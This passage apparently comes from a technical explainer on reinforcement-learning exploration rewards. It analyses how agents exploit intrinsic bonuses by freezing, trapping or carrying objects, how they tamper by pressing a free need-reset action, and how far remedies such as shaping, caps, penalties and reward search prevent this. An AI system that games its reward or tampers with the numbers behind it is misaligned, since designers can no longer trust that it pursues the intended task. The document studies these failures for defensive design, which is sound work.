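- Using the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, helped the agent reach the goal sooner and didn't lead it to avoid the goal.

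The same idea could apply to the box. Suppose the potential is the highest niche creation reward the agent has reached so far in training. The agent then gains when it sets a new record by freezing a box, but not when it only matches that record in later episodes. A more useful potential would be the model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of recorded movements, which Lidayan and colleagues propose as part of a remedy for the noisy-TV problem. If those recordings show a box moving freely, the agent gains when its model predicts free motion better, and it can't raise the potential by making the box easy to predict. However, the designer needs recordings of free motion before training starts.

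### How well shaping worked in practice

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, tested a related conversion, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), in five MiniGrid tasks. They used a count-based bonus, a bonus for varied actions and a bonus for prediction error. They trained agents with each bonus, with and without GRM, and others with no bonus, and did ten runs for each combination.

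GRM helped in some tasks and hurt in others. In a large version of DoorKey, agents with the count-based bonus learned the task in 4 of 10 runs without GRM and 6 of 10 with it. In a task that required opening two doors in the right order, they learned in all 10 runs without GRM but only 7 with it. In the small version of DoorKey, GRM delayed learning.

The researchers also measured how much each trained agent's behaviour differed from that of an agent trained without a bonus. They compared how often each agent visited each position, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). They left out the large DoorKey task because most agents never learned it.

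| Bonus | Small DoorKey | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Count-based with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Varied actions | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Varied actions with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Prediction error with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

GRM brought behaviour closer to that of the agent without a bonus in only 5 of the 12 comparisons. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers which policies are best but not which one training will find. A task can also have several equally good policies that visit different positions. The agent without a bonus is also an imperfect standard, since it failed in 2 of 10 runs on each of the small DoorKey and two-door tasks.

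If an agent has no outside task and its shaping reward sums to −φ(s₀) for every policy, then hiding, watching, trapping and freezing all have the same return, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. The designer can make the returns differ by not resetting the final potential to zero. The agent then tries to end the episode with a high potential, so if a frozen box has a high potential, the agent once again has an incentive to freeze it.

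An outside task helps only if freezing interferes with it. If the agent has to cross the room and a moving box might get in the way, the best policy for the task could include freezing the box, and shaping would not change that policy.

### Capping the reward

An upper limit on the reward per step doesn't help with freezing. Certainty, niche creation and IC2 can never exceed 0 bits per step, but once the box has been frozen for long enough, the agent receives close to that maximum at every step.

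A limit on the total reward for an episode changes more. In the invented example from the beginning, the agent earns 0.5 per step for watching, or nothing for 20 steps and then 1 per step after freezing the box. If the total can't exceed 10, the watching agent reaches the limit after 20 steps and the freezing agent after 30. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is 9.1 for watching and 7.8 for freezing. But the agent has no further reason to watch once it has reached the limit.

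Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a cap on the episode total protects a reward from exploitation. The reward imitates needs such as hunger. The agent has three needs, which it relieves by seeing new views, picking up an object and opening or closing a door. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The drive D is the sum of the three squares, and the reward at each step is the drop in the drive:

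r_t = D_t − D_{t+1}.

Like shaping rewards, these rewards telescope, so without discounting they add up to D₀ − D_T, the starting drive minus the final drive. Since the drive can't be negative, the total can't exceed the starting drive of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Metoyer proves that this limit also holds with discounting.

The agents in DoorKey received this reward in addition to the task reward. Some of them also had a free action that reset all three needs to zero. With the reset, 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, with a key, a locked door and a ball, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

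Resetting the needs is tampering rather than freezing, because it changes the numbers from which the software computes the reward and leaves the key, the door and the goal as they were. The experiment is still relevant to freezing because it separates the behaviour that earns the most reward from the behaviour an agent learns.

The reward did not favour giving up on the task. An agent that fails the task can earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer computed solutions for 200 DoorKey layouts, and every layout had one that included one or two resets and earned at least 1.46. The trained agents earned only about 0.7. These calculations assume that the agent sees the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only a small area in front of them. But agents with the same limited view reliably solved the task in most settings when they had no reset action.

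The agents also do not seem to have learned to tamper. Their actions stayed nearly random, and when needs grew at the slower of the two rates, they pressed the reset less often than chance. Metoyer's untested explanation is that an agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full-length episode, which keeps its needs low and earns most of the 0.75 without any learning. These frequent small rewards may then make it hard to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal.

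The agents could also exploit the reward without tampering, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. When the needs grew fast, many agents in DoorKey did this even without a reset action (9 of 20 at one rate and 18 of 20 at a faster one). At the fastest rate, these agents had an average return of −0.94, far less than the 0.97 or more they could have earned by solving any of the layouts. In the second task, only 1 of 80 agents was still picking up the key repeatedly at the end of training, and it solved the task anyway.

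Training may therefore still produce an agent that freezes, even when a calculation like the one for the ring shows that watching has a higher return. An action that carries no penalty and earns an immediate reward is particularly suspect, even if its total value is small.

Charging for each press restored the task. The table shows the results for DoorKey at the slower growth rate, with 20 runs per row.

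| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer had predicted that trained agents would keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and fail the task, but they all solved it, though they learned more slowly than agents without the reset action.

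### Searching for a reward automatically

A designer can let a program try many candidate rewards and keep the one that produces the best agents, instead of writing a reward by hand. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) did this with rewards of the same general kind. Each candidate had four needs, relieved by a new view, a pickup, a drop and a change to a door or box. Twelve numbers set how much each need mattered, how much an event relieved it and how fast it grew back.

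Two search methods tried 120 candidates each. One drew them at random, and the other concentrated on regions where earlier candidates had done well. Candidates were scored on two tasks by their average success rate over all of training, which Metoyer calls the area under the learning curve.

The reward selected by the second method also helped on a task that was not part of the search, where its area was 0.457, compared with 0.004 for the task reward alone and 0.064 for a novelty bonus. A reward that Metoyer had designed by hand, with events chosen to fit that task, did better, at 0.768.

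Metoyer then trained new agents in DoorKey with the selected reward and a free reset action, which had been absent during the search. With this action, the area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4. Agents trained on the task reward alone had reached an area of 0.286, though with different random seeds. The selected reward therefore appears to have been worse than no intrinsic reward when the reset action was available.

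A search can reject a candidate reward only for a failure that occurs during the search. If a designer searches in a box room without a tag action, the agent can't freeze anything, so no candidate scores lower for encouraging it. The selected reward may then encourage freezing as soon as the agent can do it. Metoyer recommends that the search include the exploits the designer can anticipate.

The score used in the search matters as much as the environment. If the search scores agents by how completely they control the box, it will select rewards that encourage freezing, even if the tag action is available throughout. To favour learning about motion, a designer could instead score candidate rewards by how well the resulting model predicts a box that is free to move.

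Both of Metoyer's papers are single-author preprints. They use one learning algorithm in small grid worlds, and neither tests a moving object. In their favour, Metoyer wrote down predictions before most of the experiments and reports the ones that failed, including 9 of the 23 hypotheses in the first paper.

### Removing or pricing the freeze action

Without the tag action, the agent can no longer freeze the box, but it can still trap the box using ordinary movement. On the ring, niche creation and IC2 both give −1 bit per step for trapping and −3 for watching, so the agent still gains 2 bits per step by trapping rather than watching. In the box room, agents trained on niche creation plus information gain usually pinned the box near a wall even though they could have tagged it.

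Removing the tagging action also prevents the agent from learning what tagging does. A designer who wants a model of everything that can happen in the room has to leave the action in or supply data on tagging separately.

Penalising the action keeps it available, but the penalty for freezing has to be much larger than the one that worked for the reset. Metoyer's agents had needs that grew back, so they had to press the reset again, and incur the penalty again, to earn more reward. A freeze is permanent, so the agent incurs the penalty once and benefits for the rest of the episode.

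In the ring example, if the agent watches for 10 steps and then freezes the object, niche creation totals about −36 bits by step 100, compared with about −270 if it keeps watching. The penalty for freezing would have to exceed about 230 bits to discourage it, or about 1,400 bits in a 500-step episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, 300 bits would be enough for an episode of any length, because later rewards count for less.

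A penalty this large could disrupt early training. The random policy in TwoRoom tagged about 17 times per episode, probably often with nothing in view. At 230 bits per tag, an untrained agent would lose about 3,900 bits per episode, far more than it could gain or lose through its other actions. It would probably learn to stop tagging before it learned anything about the objects. The designer could penalise only tags that stop something, but the software would then have to detect when an object has stopped.

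Trapping is harder to penalise because no single action corresponds to it. On the ring, a penalty of more than 2 bits for each step in contact with the object would make trapping less rewarding than watching. It would also discourage the agent from pushing the object to find out how it responds.

### Adding a term that values motion

The designer can instead add a reward that the agent loses when the object stops. State information gain does this indirectly. When it is added to niche creation on the ring, trapping and freezing earn equal reward, but no weight on it makes watching the best choice.

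A more direct term would reward the object's movement. The following calculation is idealised, like the earlier ones for the ring. Suppose the agent receives niche creation plus β for each cell the object moves. A free object moves one cell per step. A trapped object that is equally likely to be in either of two cells, wherever it was before, moves on half the steps. The rewards per step are:

- Watching: −3 + β
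- Trapping: −1 + β/2
- Freezing: 0

An agent earns the most reward by freezing objects if β is below 2, by trapping them if β is between 2 and 4, and by watching them if β is above 4. So a designer who increases β gradually to stop agents freezing objects will first get agents that trap them.

If the trapped object bounces to the other cell at every step, no value of β is high enough to make watching better than trapping. The object moves as much as a free one, so trapping is always 2 bits better. The pinned box in the box room bounced between the wall and the agent in much the same way.

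The designer can make trapping less attractive by measuring movement over a longer interval. After 10 steps, a free object on the ring is on average about 1.9 cells from its starting cell, while an object bouncing between two cells is back where it started. A weight of 1.6 per cell on this distance is enough to make watching better than both freezing and trapping.

But if the agent can carry the object, it may find another way to earn the reward. Suppose it holds the object in one cell for 10 steps, moves it to the opposite cell for the next 10, and keeps alternating. Ignoring carrying time, the object is always 4 cells from where it was 10 steps before, yet it visits only two cells. The agent then gets a higher reward than it would for watching, and the object never moves by itself.

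### Limiting the bonus or fading it out

When the agent has a main task, the designer can limit the intrinsic reward to a fraction of the main reward. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, used such a limit to train a language model on mathematics problems. The main reward r depends on whether the answer is correct. The bonus B is higher when the model gave its own response a low probability, so it encourages unusual solutions. The total is

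r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB).

Here α scales the bonus, κ sets the limit and ω is a weight that can fall during training. Without a limit, the model might write improbable, low-quality text to earn the bonus. The limit also ensures that a wrong answer with a negative reward can't have a positive total.

If ω is 1, κ is 2 and the main reward is positive, this limit keeps the bonus to at most half the main reward. A policy that earns 0.7 on the task and the full bonus then gets 1.05, more than a policy that earns 1 on the task and no bonus. The agent could therefore give up as much as a third of its main reward to get the bonus, and the limit doesn't prevent freezing the box if that reduces its main reward by less than a third. If the main reward is zero, so is the bonus, so an agent without an outside task would get no reward at all, and one with a rare task reward would get no help in finding it.

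Fading the bonus out avoids that last problem, because the bonus can be strong at the start. Dai and colleagues compared several schedules for ω, and the table shows the average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Schedule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant weight | 48.2% |
| Straight-line decrease | 48.7% |
| Cosine decrease | 49.7% |
| High weight, then an abrupt drop | 50.6% |

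A bonus that never faded brought no improvement, and the best schedule kept the bonus strong early on and then removed it. A designer has to choose the starting weight as well as the schedule. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tuned the weight separately for each bonus and task, with values ranging from 0.000001 to 1.

Caron and colleagues argue that a good exploration bonus should fade by itself as the agent learns how its surroundings work, as model information gain does. The niche creation reward tends to grow as the agent gets better at freezing objects, so a designer who uses it would have to add a separate mechanism to make it fade.

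Fading also weakens the bonus too late for a designer who wants data about motion, because the incentive to freeze objects is strongest early in training, when the model knows least about how they move. Once the bonus is gone, the agent may keep freezing objects if the main task doesn't discourage it.

### Using the exploration reward only to collect data

The designer can also give the exploration reward to a separate policy that explores and supplies data. The policy that will eventually do the task learns from that data with its own reward. Rhinehart and colleagues used two policies this way for the world model. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues mention a similar method called Action Guidance, which trains separate policies for the real reward and the shaped one.

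With this separation, the exploration reward gives the second policy no incentive to freeze boxes. If the second policy needs to move boxes, it can learn to do so from its own reward, provided the exploring policy has collected data that show how boxes move. If the exploring policy is rewarded for niche creation and freezes every box at step 20, the second policy inherits a model trained on little data of boxes moving freely.

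A few undisturbed episodes help only a little. Suppose one policy freezes every box at step 20 of 150 and another never interferes. The boxes move freely in 13% of all steps if the first policy supplies every episode, and in 22% if the second supplies 10% of them. The share reaches 91% only if the second policy supplies 90% of the episodes.

Separating the policies doesn't undo what the exploring agent does to its surroundings. A simulated room resets after each episode, but a robot that jams or breaks an object while collecting data may leave it that way for every later policy.

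### What each change removes and leaves

The table lists each change, the behaviour it removes or discourages, and the problem that can remain. It also includes the first-visit rule for novelty bonuses and the learning-progress reward, both of which have similar limits.

| Change | Behaviour it removes or discourages | Problem that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping with a difference of potentials | Freezing that lowers the return on an outside task | Freezing that doesn't affect the task; no direction without a task |
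| Cap on the episode's total bonus | Freezing to collect ever more reward | Settling for an easy source of the capped reward |
| Automatic search for a reward | Exploits that occur during the search and lower the score | Exploits that become available later |
| No freeze action | Freezing | Trapping and hiding |
| Charge for freezing | Freezing, if the charge exceeds all the later gains | Trapping |
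| Reward for the object's movement | Freezing | Trapping an object that keeps bouncing; carrying it back and forth |
| Bonus limited to a fraction of the main reward | Abandoning the main task for the bonus | Freezing that costs little of the main reward |
| Bonus that fades out | Freezing for the bonus late in training | Freezing early in training; habits that outlast the bonus |
| Exploration reward used only for data | Freezing by the final policy for the sake of that reward | Freezing while collecting the data |
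| First-visit rule | Holding an object in a rare position | Freezing it after it has been everywhere |
| Learning progress | Watching random motion indefinitely | Freezing once the model stops improving |
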